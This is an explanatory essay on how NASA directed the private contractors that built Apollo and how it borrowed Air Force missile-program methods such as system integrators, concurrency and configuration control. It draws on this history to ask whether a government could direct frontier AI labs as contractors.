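# Apollo's contractor management as a model for government-directed AI labs

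## How Apollo was bought from private industry

The Apollo program was the United States' effort to land people on the Moon. President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, the first crew landed in July 1969, and five more landings followed. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a civilian agency that opened in 1958, ran the program. Private companies built nearly all of the hardware, and NASA owned none of these companies.

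Some proposals and scenarios for a national effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most or all intellectual work that people do) assume that a government could work in much the same way. A handful of private companies, the frontier labs, now develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Could a state direct them as contractors, as NASA directed aerospace firms, without owning them? That depends on what NASA's authority over its contractors consisted of, which is partly a matter of organization and partly a matter of how the companies earned their profit. (The company Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has no connection with the space program.)

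### NASA and its contractors

NASA's headquarters in Washington defended the budget before Congress, divided the money among programs and monitored their progress. Its Office of Manned Space Flight, which George Mueller headed from 1963, ran Apollo through three field centers. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston managed the spacecraft and controlled the missions. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, under the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, managed the Saturn rockets. The Kennedy Space Center in Florida handled the launches. Most of the technical knowledge was in the centers. According to *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982), center staff wrote the specifications, did most of the preliminary work of choosing a contractor, and then supervised it.

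A prime contractor is a company that contracts directly with the government for a major piece of a system. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, a chapter of a NASA history, lists the prime contractors for the Saturn V, the rocket that sent crews to the Moon, and Levine names those for the spacecraft.

| Piece | Builder | Supervising center |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V first stage | Boeing | Marshall |
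| Saturn V second stage | North American Aviation | Marshall |
| Saturn V third stage | Douglas Aircraft | Marshall |
| Engines for all three stages | Rocketdyne, a division of North American | Marshall |
| Saturn V instruments | IBM | Marshall |
| Command and service modules (crew cabin, and the engine and supplies behind it) | North American Aviation | Houston |
| Lunar module (the lander) | Grumman | Houston |
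| Guidance and navigation | Instrumentation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Houston |

North American thus had a hand in every stage of the rocket and built the cabin as well.

None of these firms built a whole Moon rocket, so someone had to make the separate pieces work together. Levine doubts that Apollo ever had a single system integrator to do this. Marshall hired Boeing to fit the Saturn V's stages together. Headquarters hired General Electric to help with reliability and with checking out the assembled hardware, and it asked the telephone company AT&T to set up a new firm, Bellcomm, to work out what the lunar missions required. A "hardware ban" in General Electric's contract barred the company from becoming a prime contractor for the rocket stages or the spacecraft it was helping to check, unless NASA's leadership gave special permission.

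### Money, people and the number of companies

Apollo cost $25.4 billion by the count Congress received in 1973, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Government Contractors Helped Send a Man to the Moon* (2019). The historian Stephen Johnson writes in *The Secret of Apollo* that the program "purportedly" cost more than $19 billion through the first landing. The Saturn rockets alone cost $9.3 billion. *10 Things You May Not Know About the Apollo Program* (Andrews, 2016) cites a 2008 Congressional Research Service estimate of $98 billion, adjusted for inflation.

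During the 1960s, NASA spent between 80 and 90 percent of its total budget on contracts, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. Levine reports that business firms' share of NASA's direct procurement rose from 52 percent in fiscal year 1960 to 83 percent in fiscal year 1967, while the share going to other government bodies fell from 32 percent to 8 percent.

Contractors also employed most of the workers. A NASA spokesperson told ClearanceJobs that there were 33,200 federal employees and 377,000 contractor employees in the mid-1960s, or about eleven contractor employees for each civil servant. In 1960 the contractors had employed only 36,500. Levine puts the combined peak at 420,000, at the start of 1966, and by 1969 the total had dropped to 218,000. These totals appear to cover everyone working for NASA, not only those on Apollo, which may be why Johnson's number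 for Apollo is lower, at 300,000.

The number of companies that took part is less certain. Johnson reports 20,000 contractors and 200 universities, while American Spacecraft says the Apollo program office coordinated "more than 500 contractors". The most likely explanation is that the smaller figure covers only the firms the program office dealt with, while the larger includes subcontractors and their suppliers, down to the makers of individual parts. The extent of subcontracting fits this explanation. Levine found that 40 to 50 percent of the dollars in NASA's major research and development contracts went to subcontractors, and the Saturn V's prime contractors alone had more than 250 of them.

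If that is right, NASA directed the prime contractors closely and reached most of the other companies, out of some 20,000, through them. NASA's relationship with the prime contractors is the relevant one for AI, since a frontier lab in a national program would have a role like that of Boeing or North American, not that of a valve supplier.

### What each type of contract rewards

NASA could seldom buy things the way a government can buy trucks, by describing them, advertising for bids and taking the lowest, because it often had to order things whose main features nobody could yet specify. For example, it negotiated the contract for the J-2 engine before it had a firm requirement for such an engine. The required firing time then rose in steps from 250 seconds to more than 500, which no bidder could have priced in advance.

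NASA negotiated its research and development contracts. A source evaluation board scored the companies' proposals, and the administrator himself chose the winner of any contract worth $5 million or more. In 1961 most of these contracts were cost-plus-fixed-fee, under which the government pays all the company's allowable costs and adds a fixed sum as profit. NASA came to favor incentive contracts, under which the profit rises or falls with the result. The opposite extreme from cost-plus-fixed-fee is the firm-fixed-price contract, under which the company gets an agreed sum whatever the work costs.

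A hypothetical contract has an expected cost of $100 million and a fee of $7 million. In the incentive version, the company bears 20 cents of every dollar above the expected cost and keeps 20 cents of every dollar below it. Its fee, in millions of dollars, is 7 + 0.2 × (100 − actual cost).

| Actual cost | Cost-plus-fixed-fee | Incentive contract | Firm fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | Profit $7 million; government pays $97 million | Profit $9 million; government pays $99 million | Profit $17 million; government pays $107 million |
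| $100 million | Profit $7 million; government pays $107 million | Profit $7 million; government pays $107 million | Profit $7 million; government pays $107 million |
| $120 million | Profit $7 million; government pays $127 million | Profit $3 million; government pays $123 million | Loss $13 million; government pays $107 million |

If costs overrun by $20 million, a company on a fixed fee loses nothing, while one on the incentive contract loses more than half its profit, even though the government still pays $16 million of the overrun. Incentive contracts also set a minimum and a maximum fee. If the minimum here were $2 million, the company would reach it at a cost of $125 million, and the government would pay every dollar beyond that, as it does under a fixed fee.

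Levine even calls overruns profitable for a contractor on a fixed fee. The fee alone can't make them profitable, since $7 million is a thinner margin on $120 million than on $100 million. But the reimbursed costs include the salaries of engineers whom the company would presumably like to keep busy until the next contract. Levine is more convincing in his main complaint, that such a company had more reason to concentrate on winning the contract, often with an unrealistically low bid, than on managing it. Cost estimates were sometimes off by more than 200 percent.

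Pressure for change came from several sides. In April 1962 a task force under the budget director, David Bell, recommended more incentives for cutting costs and improving performance, in the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development*. The Defense Department was already moving in that direction. In November 1963 NASA ordered a substantial cut in cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. Levine counts one new incentive contract in fiscal year 1961 and thirty-four in fiscal year 1964, and by the start of fiscal year 1967 NASA was managing about 200. Converting old contracts was slow, taking from 1962 through 1965 for the Apollo spacecraft and for Gemini, the two-man program that preceded it.

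NASA paid the consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton to study whether incentive contracts helped. In 1966 the firm reported on fifteen contracts worth $1.5 billion, or 62 percent of NASA's incentive contracts by value. It found that incentives, properly applied, did better than fixed fees at getting hardware delivered on time and to specification. But it found little connection between incentives and how hard companies tried. Companies tried hard because they wanted the next contract, or because a failure in manned spaceflight would be so public. Contract terms also seemed largely unable to control cost growth. Because NASA commissioned this study of its own policy, the findings call for some caution, but the unflattering ones make the favorable ones more believable.

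By then NASA had also worked out that an incentive contract was suitable when the work needed no significant technological breakthrough or intensive technical direction, the cost could be estimated, and the contractor had almost complete freedom in how it performed. Much of NASA's development work did not meet these conditions. Center staff worked around this by changing the contract as the work matured. They used a fixed fee for research and early development, incentives once the requirements had firmed up, and something close to a fixed price when the cost became predictable. Even so, Levine thinks NASA never resolved the contradiction between fixed targets and changing programs.

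### Webb's case for contracting out

James Webb ran NASA from 1961 to 1968. He was a lawyer who had directed the federal budget, served as under secretary of state and sat on the board of an aircraft company. He thought contracting out was good policy as well as convenient.

Contracting was convenient because the companies already had engineers and plants, and they could hire outside the civil service's rules on pay and dismissal. They could also shrink when the work declined. NASA officials argued that it made no sense to hire a large number of civil servants quickly only to let them go six to eight years later, and the workforce's fall from 420,000 people to 218,000 in about three years suggests they had a point.

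NASA's contracting also had a political side, though prime contract money was concentrated in a few states. Between 1962 and 1969, California, New York and Louisiana received 60 percent of NASA's research and development dollars in prime contracts. Subcontracting then spread a good part of that money to other states. In fiscal year 1969, subcontracts on fifty-eight large prime contracts came to $418 million, and only $120 million of that stayed in the states that held the prime contracts. Levine treats this spread as a by-product of the work, but he also lists nationwide support among NASA's reasons for distributing its funds widely.

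In his foreword to Levine's history, Webb writes that NASA relied on industry "not as vendors, but as research and development partners". He says NASA's policy was to avoid drawing on its partners' strength in ways that weakened them, and that companies, universities and government bodies should each come out of the work stronger for their own purposes. He wanted as many able people as possible to work on the hardest problems, because nobody could know in advance who would solve them. Webb was describing his own record, years afterward. Universities also received only about 3 percent of NASA's procurement money, not counting the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology ran for NASA.

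His language of partnership doesn't quite fit Levine's account of NASA's practice, in which the agency preferred to deal with companies as buyer to seller and to keep them at a distance. Webb disliked the captive research organizations that the Air Force had set up, because with such organizations of its own, NASA would be responsible for keeping them alive as well as for judging their work. The two descriptions may fit different stages, with NASA wanting distance while it chose a company and judged the results, and cooperation in between.

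The Bureau of the Budget's task force, whose report Webb signed, concluded that contracting out was in the national interest as long as full-time government officials decided what work to do, who should do it and at what cost, and the government had scientists and engineers on its own staff who could evaluate the outcome. NASA's people disagreed about how much of this in-house competence was enough. When defects turned up in the Saturn V's second stage, von Braun's engineers in Huntsville took apart every stage that North American delivered, which nearly stopped production. Webb told von Braun to stop, saying "We've got to trust American industry." At the meeting that followed, one of the engineers held up a rag they had found inside the hardware. According to American Spacecraft, the compromise was a rule that 10 percent of all NASA's funding should go to maintaining in-house expertise and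 checking the contractors' work.

NASA still came to rely on contractors for some of the checking. According to Levine, about 3,500 contractor employees worked under its service contracts in 1962, alongside 23,500 government employees. By May 1968 there were 31,500, almost as many as the 33,200 government employees. Robert Gilruth, who directed the Houston center, accepted that NASA could never have staffed Apollo with civil servants alone, but he thought its own engineering capability should have been greater.

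### Ownership, regulation and direction by contract

A state can have power over a company in several ways, and arguments about AI labs often confuse them. A state that owns a company, as it does after nationalizing a private one, appoints the managers and can set them to any task. If the state regulates a company instead, the owners keep it and decide what to make, within rules that apply whether or not the government buys anything. Under a contract, the company agrees, for money, to build what the state specifies, let inspectors in and accept the state's judgment of the result. The state gains only the rights in the contract. NASA could reject a rocket stage that Boeing had built for it, but being Boeing's customer gave it no say over Boeing's airliners.

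In practice, governments combine ownership, purchasing and regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission owned laboratories that companies and universities operated under contract. NASA took title to inventions its contractors made while doing its research and development, so its purchases included some ownership. It also used contracts to apply rules unrelated to space, and it investigated complaints of employment discrimination against more than 200 contractors and subcontractors. Some writers on AI expect the state to combine such means step by step until it controls the labs without ever buying them, a process they call soft nationalization.

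NASA's contractors were willing to sign its contracts partly because many of them had few other customers. In 1958, according to the Bureau of the Budget, military sales made up 99.2 percent of the Martin Company's business and 67 percent of Beech's, the lowest share among the aircraft firms it compared. At General Motors the share was 5 percent. A company as dependent on the government as Martin can hardly defy it, whatever the contract says. So some of the obedience NASA got from its contractors probably came from this dependence, and an identical contract would give the government less control over an AI lab that earned most of its money elsewhere.

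NASA also depended on its contractors, and it could threaten to switch suppliers only when it had a workable alternative. When it needed ten improved Delta rockets, officials calculated that switching would cost an extra $10 million to $20 million and delay the launches by eighteen to thirty months, so they negotiated only with the existing supplier.

An agency with the right to inspect a company's work and order changes still needs people who know how to do it. Several of NASA's centers had begun as research laboratories, and headquarters could not quickly turn them into managers of large development contracts. The Air Force had already faced the same problem with its ballistic missiles, and NASA borrowed its methods and some of its officers.

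## The Air Force missile program that gave NASA its methods

In May 1954 the Air Force made the Atlas, an intercontinental ballistic missile, its highest priority in research and development. It had favored bombers and jet fighters over such missiles since the Second World War, but the hydrogen bomb changed that. The Soviet Union tested one in 1953. That same year the mathematician John von Neumann told Bernard Schriever, an Air Force planning officer, that scientists would soon have warheads small and powerful enough to put on a missile. By August 1954 Schriever was a brigadier general in charge of the missile effort.

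He could order and pay for a missile, but he and his scientific advisers did not believe the Air Force had the technical expertise to manage its development. *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (Johnson, 2002) describes how he hired that expertise from a small private company, against the wishes of the aircraft industry.

### The choice of Ramo-Wooldridge

Schriever's advisers had in mind the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In February 1954 a committee under von Neumann recommended a similar organization for missiles, in which an "unusually competent group of scientists and engineers" would have overall technical direction. Air Force regulations, however, called for one prime contractor to take charge of a whole weapon and hire other companies as subcontractors. Under that usual practice, the job would probably have gone to Convair,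 an aircraft company in San Diego that had worked on the Atlas since 1946 and had kept the project going with its own money after the Air Force canceled it in 1948.

Schriever turned down both arrangements. He concluded that the Manhattan Project was of limited use as a model because a missile was much more complex than an atomic bomb, combining many different technologies, most of them immature. A prime contractor would leave the Air Force with little leverage and could hide problems among its subcontractors. He distrusted Convair in particular because it was keeping the guidance and electronics in-house despite having little experience with either.

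He made Ramo-Wooldridge the system integrator. Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had founded the company in 1953 after leaving Hughes Aircraft. Convair and the other builders became "associate contractors", each with its own contract from the Air Force. Ramo-Wooldridge worked out how the parts had to fit together, and it could issue technical directives that the builders' contracts required them to follow. As a private company, it could pay scientists more than the civil service could. It also had no factory and few other customers, which made it easy for the Air Force to direct.

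Schriever thus kept more of the committee's advice than his rejection of the Manhattan Project suggests, because scientists still directed the work, but from inside a company. Trevor Gardner, the Air Force official who helped set up the committee, had picked Ramo-Wooldridge to do its paperwork, and he and Ramo had once lived in the same apartment building. Edmund Beard argued in an earlier history of the missile program that Gardner's backing had settled the choice of company in advance. Johnson disagrees, pointing to Schriever's years of work with scientists and his other reasons for wanting a new company. Gardner was one of Schriever's most important supporters, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

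### The nose cone

Ramo-Wooldridge's first important result concerned the nose cone, which carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. Convair's design would have become too hot on reentry to test in a laboratory. Working with the Atomic Energy Commission and outside scientists, Ramo-Wooldridge found that a blunt nose cone would stay cool enough to test and weigh half as much. A lighter nose cone needs less fuel and structure beneath it, so the rest of the missile could shrink too.

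| | Convair's design | With the blunt nose cone |
|---|---|---|
| Nose cone | About 7,000 pounds | 3,500 pounds |
| Whole missile | 460,000 pounds | 240,000 pounds |
| Engines | 5 | 3 |

Every pound saved on the nose cone took about 63 pounds off the missile. The result discredited Convair's claim to expertise and convinced Schriever and his superiors that they had chosen well. Ramo-Wooldridge also recalculated the flight path of the Titan, a second missile that the Martin Company was building, and added 600 miles to its range. Schriever and Ramo-Wooldridge needed to prove that the company was worth its fee, so they documented such successes carefully. The record therefore probably leaves out some of the company's mistakes. Even so, a missile that needs three engines instead of five is a large improvement.

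### Convair's campaign and the hardware ban

By December 1954 Convair was campaigning against Ramo-Wooldridge through the aircraft industry's trade association. Convair argued that the Atlas was ready for production engineering and that Schriever's scientists were delaying it with endless studies. The president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, agreed. The nose cone is the best evidence against this charge, because going straight to production would have given the Air Force a missile almost twice as heavy as it needed. Convair and its allies also said that Ramo-Wooldridge's role reduced competition. Schriever replied that makers of electronics, computers and guidance equipment could now compete for contracts without going through a prime contractor.

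Over the longer term, the companies worried that the arrangement would set a precedent for close Air Force control over their work, and they expected Ramo-Wooldridge to become a powerful competitor with inside information about everyone else's capabilities. Schriever could hardly give way on control, which was the point of the arrangement. But he needed some support from the industry, so on February 24, 1955, the Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from producing hardware for any missile program on which it served as adviser and systems engineer. NASA later applied the same idea in its "hardware ban" on General Electric. Convair kept a large role, building the Atlas's airframe and assembling the missile. Convair stopped hindering the Atlas after Schriever met the company's president in June 1955, though it went on opposing Ramo-Wooldridge by other means.

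Johnson writes in *The Secret of Apollo* that "on both counts, the aircraft industry was correct." The Air Force did supervise its contractors more closely. When Schriever's technical director, Charles Terhune, suspected that Convair was behind schedule, he sent it fifty questions and then took a team of officers and Ramo-Wooldridge experts to the plant for a week. He found the answers superficial, so the team stayed a second week. When Convair's president asked to see the preliminary findings, Terhune expected a private meeting but found twenty-five of the company's managers and engineers waiting. He went through his forty findings one by one. Terhune later sent similar teams to Martin. Without such experts, an Air Force officer would have had trouble recognizing superficial answers.

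The fear of a new competitor came true more slowly, because the ban covered only the missile programs. Ramo and Wooldridge believed their company could not grow without manufacturing, so they went into semiconductors, computers for controlling industrial processes, and aircraft components. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the company even got permission to build some missile hardware, for testing nose cones. It then built space probes, including Pioneer 1, which NASA launched in October 1958. That same month, the company merged with Thompson Products, its original investor, to form Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge, later known as TRW.

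The new company made its missile advisers a separate subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, with its own board. Competitors still attacked the subsidiary's "intimate and privileged position" at congressional hearings in early 1959. The secretary of the Air Force vetoed a plan to sell it to public investors because private owners would still be running it for profit. In September 1959 he asked the Air Force Management Study Committee, under Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology, to review the arrangement. The committee recommended moving much of the advisory work to a nonprofit corporation. Its recommendation is more persuasive because several of its members had helped choose Ramo-Wooldridge. Schriever agreed reluctantly, since he feared losing skilled people, and the nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, opened in June 1960. At his insistence, Space Technology Laboratories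 kept its role in the missile programs.

The ban slowed Ramo-Wooldridge's growth as a competitor in missiles, but it couldn't stop the company from learning about its rivals or from using the Air Force's money and prestige to grow elsewhere. A government that hired an outside company to direct AI labs would probably have the same problem, because a company that knew enough to direct the labs could also compete with them.

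### Concurrency

To build missiles quickly, Schriever used concurrency, which means developing, testing and producing a weapon at the same time. Before the Second World War, the Army's air arm had bought aircraft more slowly. A company built a prototype, the Army tested it, the company built an improved one, and the Army tested that before ordering aircraft in quantity. This sequence could not work for missiles. A pilot could fly a prototype aircraft hundreds of times, but every missile test destroyed a missile, so testing required a production line from the start.

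Schriever went further by having contractors build launch bases and the Air Force plan training and maintenance while the engineers were still changing the design. He began the Titan as a backup to the Atlas, and for some subsystems he hired a second company, partly so that the first would know the Air Force could replace it. Gardner explained the policy by saying, "We have to buy time with money."

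To move at this speed, Schriever also needed freedom from the rest of the Air Force. In 1955 he showed Gardner that building test facilities for the missiles required thirty-eight approvals or concurrences. They formed a study group to recommend changes, and Schriever later admitted they had "loaded" it with people who would "come up with the right answers". President Eisenhower had already made the missiles the nation's top defense priority, and in November 1955 the secretary of defense approved the group's procedures. From then on, Schriever submitted one development plan a year to one committee in the secretary's office, and the missiles had their own budget. An investigation had found that contracts for industrial facilities took an average of 251 days to issue, and by 1958 the average had fallen to 43 days.

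Johnson calls this the Air Force's first full use of project management, in which one manager controls both a project's technical work and its money. By contrast, the central office of a European rocket program in the 1960s had no power to award contracts or direct the engineering, and every flight that combined stages from different countries failed.

The Air Force's ordinary procedures had been slow, but they had kept the technical work consistent with the contracts and the budget. Schriever's office often told companies to start work under a short letter contract and left the negotiation for later. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers preferred persuading a contractor to issuing a formal directive, so many design changes were never recorded in the contract. When the procurement officers began negotiating, they found that the companies had been building things that nobody had officially ordered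 and no budget covered. A committee concluded in June 1956 that almost everyone had been "more interested in getting his work done fast than in observing regulations". By early 1957 the Air Force required cost estimates for the directives and a contract meeting after each technical meeting.

Concurrency also made engineering mistakes more expensive, because a flaw might affect missiles already on the production line, the tools that made them, the launch bases and the crews' training, as well as the prototype. The Air Force threw out production tools and rebuilt bases for this reason.

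### From test failures to change control

The Atlas began flying in mid-1957. The first two flights ended in engine failures, the third succeeded, and the first series finished with three successes and five failures. The next two series did about as badly. The Atlas D, the first version in its operational form, succeeded on 68 percent of its flights. Of its 13 failures, only two came from design flaws, while two came from engine problems, five from random failures of parts and four from mistakes by personnel.

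These causes suggest why better design alone could not solve the problem. Ramo-Wooldridge had calculated that a missile needed to succeed in 90 percent of its test flights to have a 50 percent chance of working in war. To reach 90 percent, each subsystem could fail only 2 to 3 percent of the time. For example, if four subsystems fail independently and each works 97.5 percent of the time, the chance that all four work is 0.975⁴, or about 90 percent. Test flights could not confirm such a low failure rate, because a subsystem with a 2.5 percent failure rate fails on average once in forty flights, and the first Atlas series had eight.

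The engineers therefore had to find weak parts on the ground. Space Technology Laboratories stressed components until they broke, shook them on vibration tables, and fired the engines with the missile tied to the pad. It reported every failure to a central database. Inspectors watched and documented the manufacturing, and the military gave them a separate reporting line so that neither the contractor nor government officials could press them to approve bad work.

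The failures continued. In 1960 an Atlas and a Titan each blew up at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, destroying their test facilities. The Air Force told Congress that its missiles were nearly 80 percent reliable, but one of Schriever's deputies, Colonel Ray Soper, called this "optimistically inaccurate" and put the number at 56 percent. The bomber command, which had an interest in the matter, reported a "zero probability" of launching an Atlas and hitting a target, and asked for more bombers. Congress had trouble checking these claims because its auditors, the GAO, could not get basic records on the Atlas, the Titan and the shorter-range Thor, though they still found management weaknesses.

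Some tests failed simply because the missile on the launch pad did not match its drawings. In the rush to fix problems, contractors, launch crews and the Air Force had changed the hardware without recording the changes, so an engineer studying the design of a failed missile might not know what had flown.

The remedy was configuration control, the rule that no part of an approved design may change until a named board has weighed the effect on performance, cost and schedule. Boeing had used such a board on its aircraft to make sure every affected department reviewed a change, and it brought the practice to the missile program. Suppose an engineer wants to raise the voltage of a power supply from 5 to 7 volts. Every component that draws on that supply may have to change too, so the board lets the engineers responsible for those components object before anyone alters the hardware.

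Managers then began using the board to control costs as well. Engineers who proposed a change had to estimate its cost and its effect on the schedule, and managers rejected proposals without these estimates. The government committed itself to paying for changes the board approved, while contractors bore the cost of any they made without approval. Managers could now predict a project's cost, hold engineers to their estimates, and stop companies from changing the design informally and charging the government afterward.

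Configuration control became the center of systems management, the practices one office uses to plan, coordinate and check the work of many contractors on a single complex product. Johnson sees it as a compromise among the groups working on the missiles. Military officers wanted speed, scientists wanted novelty, engineers wanted a product that worked, and managers wanted predictable costs. Schriever at first gave most weight to the officers and scientists, but the test failures strengthened the engineers and managers. The Air Force kept concurrency alongside the new formal rules. According to Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis, who described the procedures at an Air Force conference in 1962, concurrency "requires MORE formality, not LESS".

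### Minuteman and Samuel Phillips

The Air Force applied these methods most consistently to the Minuteman, a solid-fueled missile. Crews needed hours or days to prepare a liquid-fueled missile, and both 1960 explosions happened during propellant loading. A solid-fueled missile could be kept ready to launch within seconds. Edward Hall, the propulsion engineer who had pressed for the Minuteman, was too abrasive to run the program for long, so Terhune recruited Colonel Samuel Phillips. An Edwards Air Force Base profile of Phillips attributes the choice to his work on the Thor.

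Phillips became Minuteman's director in 1959, and the program set up configuration control that fall. It isn't clear whether he or Boeing, which assembled and tested the missile, first thought of tying costs to design changes, but Phillips saw the value of the idea and promoted it vigorously. Minuteman also flew complete missiles from the first test, whereas the Atlas engineers had added subsystems over a series of flights.

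Unlike the earlier missiles, Minuteman came in on schedule and at its planned cost. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Phillips's methods, because a solid-fueled missile has no liquid propellant to leak and no turbines to fail. The later record of the liquid-fueled rockets is some evidence that the methods helped. Once the Air Force had tightened its procedures, the Atlas, the Titan and a rocket based on the Thor became satellite launchers, and from the mid-1960s all of them succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. By then, though, their engineers also had years of failures to learn from.

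Phillips became a brigadier general at 39, the youngest general in the Air Force. In 1963 his record drew the attention of George Mueller, NASA's new head of manned spaceflight, who had come from Space Technology Laboratories. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Gen. Samuel C. Phillips*, Mueller wanted to borrow him as program controller for manned spaceflight. Schriever agreed to let him go only if NASA made him director of the Apollo program.

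## The reorganization of Apollo in 1963 and 1964

Mueller wanted an officer with Phillips's record because NASA had been bad at predicting what its manned programs would cost. McDonnell Aircraft's contract for the capsule of Mercury, the program that put the first Americans into space, grew from $19.45 million to $143.4 million, according to Landis, in *50 Years After the Eagle Landed*, an Air Force history article. That is more than seven times the original sum, and the overruns began within a month of the program's approval. Gemini, which came next, went from $531 million to about $1.35 billion in two years. (The higher figure appears in the article as $1,354,000, which must be a misprint for $1,354 million. Gemini's total is $1.3 billion in the Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, and the accounts in American Spacecraft's *Appendix E-2* come to $1,147.3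 million by the end of 1966 for the Gemini project office's share alone.)

Some of this growth came from changes in what NASA wanted. In December 1961 its planners allowed $113 million for the Titan II missiles that would launch Gemini. American Spacecraft reports that the Air Force's estimate was over $164 million by March 1962. In the meantime, NASA had asked for a malfunction detection system and other changes to make the missile safe for a crew. By the end of 1966 the rockets had cost $283 million.

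Apollo was behind schedule. Soon after Mueller arrived, he asked two veterans of his office, John Disher and Adelbert Tischler, to estimate the chances of landing on the Moon by 1970. They put the chances at one in ten, according to American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes*. He also sent two deputies to North American's plant in Downey, California, where they learned that the first command module meant for orbital flight was ten months late. Harrison Storms, who ran the division building it, admitted the delay but said NASA had made decisions late and was still ordering changes that slowed the factory.

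Storms had a point. NASA did not decide how its crews would travel to the Moon until July 1962, and North American worked under a provisional letter contract from late 1961 until August 1963. During 1963 NASA headquarters was still drafting Apollo's specifications, and it stamped many of the pages "TBD", for "to be determined", so contractors could not build to them.

Brainerd Holmes, Mueller's predecessor, told Congress in March 1963 that the administration's refusal to ask for extra funds had delayed Gemini and Apollo by four or five months. Holmes thought he had a mandate from the president to win a race to the Moon, but Webb refused to take money from NASA's other programs to pay for it. Kennedy twice backed Webb, and Holmes went back to industry. The two explanations for the delay could both be true, but Webb could act on only one of them without new money, and he reorganized NASA in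 1963.

### General Electric and Bellcomm

Webb and Holmes had already tried to strengthen headquarters by hiring outside experts. In February 1962 they gave General Electric a contract that covered integration, reliability, and the equipment for checking out the assembled hardware. Integration meant confirming, for example, that electrical signals were compatible where one company's hardware connected to another's. General Electric's teams at the centers and the contractors' plants were to report their findings to Holmes's office.

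General Electric's integration task set off a dispute that lasted a year and a half, though few people objected to its checkout equipment. American Spacecraft's *Apollo Integration* follows the dispute almost month by month. In April 1962 the directors of Marshall and of the launch center in Florida agreed to oppose the integration task together. North American, Boeing and Douglas did not want General Electric, a competitor, supervising them. In May Holmes conceded that General Electric would work for the centers and would give no orders to the companies building the stages. That August, officials of the three centers met to define the company's tasks in a way that would, according to the record, "minimize interference from [NASA] Headquarters". Houston's Apollo manager told the company in capital letters to do nothing without a work order from his office. Edward Miller of General Electric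 recalled that people in Houston "considered us Headquarters spies."

By November a NASA official had told Holmes that the centers could not work with General Electric. The House space committee, uneasy about one contractor seeming to direct others, gave the contract considerable attention in its hearings. In August 1963 NASA dropped the plan. General Electric kept the checkout and reliability work and became a consultant and data processor for headquarters, while a review board of NASA's own officials took over coordinating the pieces. The contract still grew to more than $615 million, much of it for checkout equipment. NASA did not give a company a broad integration role again until 1967, when it hired Boeing.

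The Air Force had given Ramo-Wooldridge a similar task eight years earlier, and that arrangement lasted. Unlike General Electric, Ramo-Wooldridge could issue binding directives, and it did not yet compete with the companies it directed. The most important difference was probably that the Air Force lacked the expertise in-house, while NASA already had thousands of engineers in centers that regarded integration as their job.

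Bellcomm, which AT&T set up at Webb's request, lasted better. It began work in March 1962, never had more than 200 people, and did systems analysis, studying the rocket, spacecraft and mission as a whole to find out what each part had to do. Its engineers helped headquarters compare ways of reaching the Moon and then defend the one it chose, in which a small lander would separate from the main spacecraft in lunar orbit.

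When Joseph Shea, who directed systems work at headquarters, asked Bellcomm to calculate reference trajectories, the detailed paths a mission would follow, John Mayer in Houston objected that his group had been doing this for two years. Mayer's group also complained that Bellcomm, which was not always on the scene, sometimes gave headquarters out-of-date information that the group had to spend time correcting. Still, the centers could put up with Bellcomm because it only advised and did not claim authority over anyone's hardware.

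In September 1963 Houston asked whether NASA could fly three manned missions on the Saturn I, the first and smallest of the Saturn rockets, instead of four. Mueller canceled all four, drawing on a Bellcomm study that recommended ending the Saturn I after its tenth flight. Marshall estimated that this would save $280 million. A few weeks later Mueller changed how NASA would test the Saturn V.

### Mueller's authority and the five offices

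Mueller could do this because Webb had given him more power than Holmes had. Until 1963 Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, had acted as general manager of the whole agency. That year, according to American Spacecraft, Webb put each center under an associate administrator in Washington. Mueller got Houston, Marshall and the launch center.

At first he used this power carefully. He hosted the three directors, Gilruth, von Braun and Kurt Debus, at his house to explain his plans, and then visited their centers. He told them that Apollo would miss its date unless headquarters had the final say. In September 1963 he cut the Manned Space Flight Management Council, which had grown to more than a dozen members, to himself and the three directors. It would meet as a board of directors and expect detailed briefings from the technical managers.

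Mueller also divided his own staff into five offices for each program and told the centers to set up the same five in their program offices. People at NASA called them "GEM boxes", after his initials. American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn* lists what each office did in the Saturn V office at Marshall.

| Office | Work in the Saturn V program |
|---|---|
| Program control | Budgets, schedules, contracts, logistics and configuration management |
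| Systems engineering | The description of the mission and the overall specifications |
| Test | Test plans and standards, and the requirements for checking out hardware |
| Reliability and quality | Quality standards, including those in contracts, and failure reports |
| Flight operations | Making sure that flight hardware was ready for a crew |

Formal orders still went from Mueller to the center director and from him to the program manager. But test and budget staff in Huntsville spoke by telephone every day with their counterparts in Washington, so a center director could no longer decide how much headquarters knew. Mueller thought the centers were too independent and reported too seldom, and he said he wanted communication "below center level".

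The five offices caused some friction inside the centers. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V program at Marshall, gave the heads of these offices the same rank as the managers of the rocket's stages because he thought the stage managers looked after their own stages and neglected the vehicle. The two groups often fought. Marshall's other program offices gave the stage or engine managers more authority. Rudolph also kept notebooks listing who was responsible for each major system at Marshall, at the other centers and at the contractor, so his staff knew whom to call if a valve failed.

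### How a problem reached Washington

In the early years, a contractor's problem often did not reach Washington. In 1961, launch team engineers met twice with Douglas about how crews would load propellant into its upper stage for the Saturn I, and they thought Douglas had agreed to remote, automatic controls. In September, one of the engineers, Orvil Sparkman, visited the company's plant in Santa Monica and found that Douglas had designed the panels for manual loading. The launch team prevailed in October, but only after Marshall intervened.

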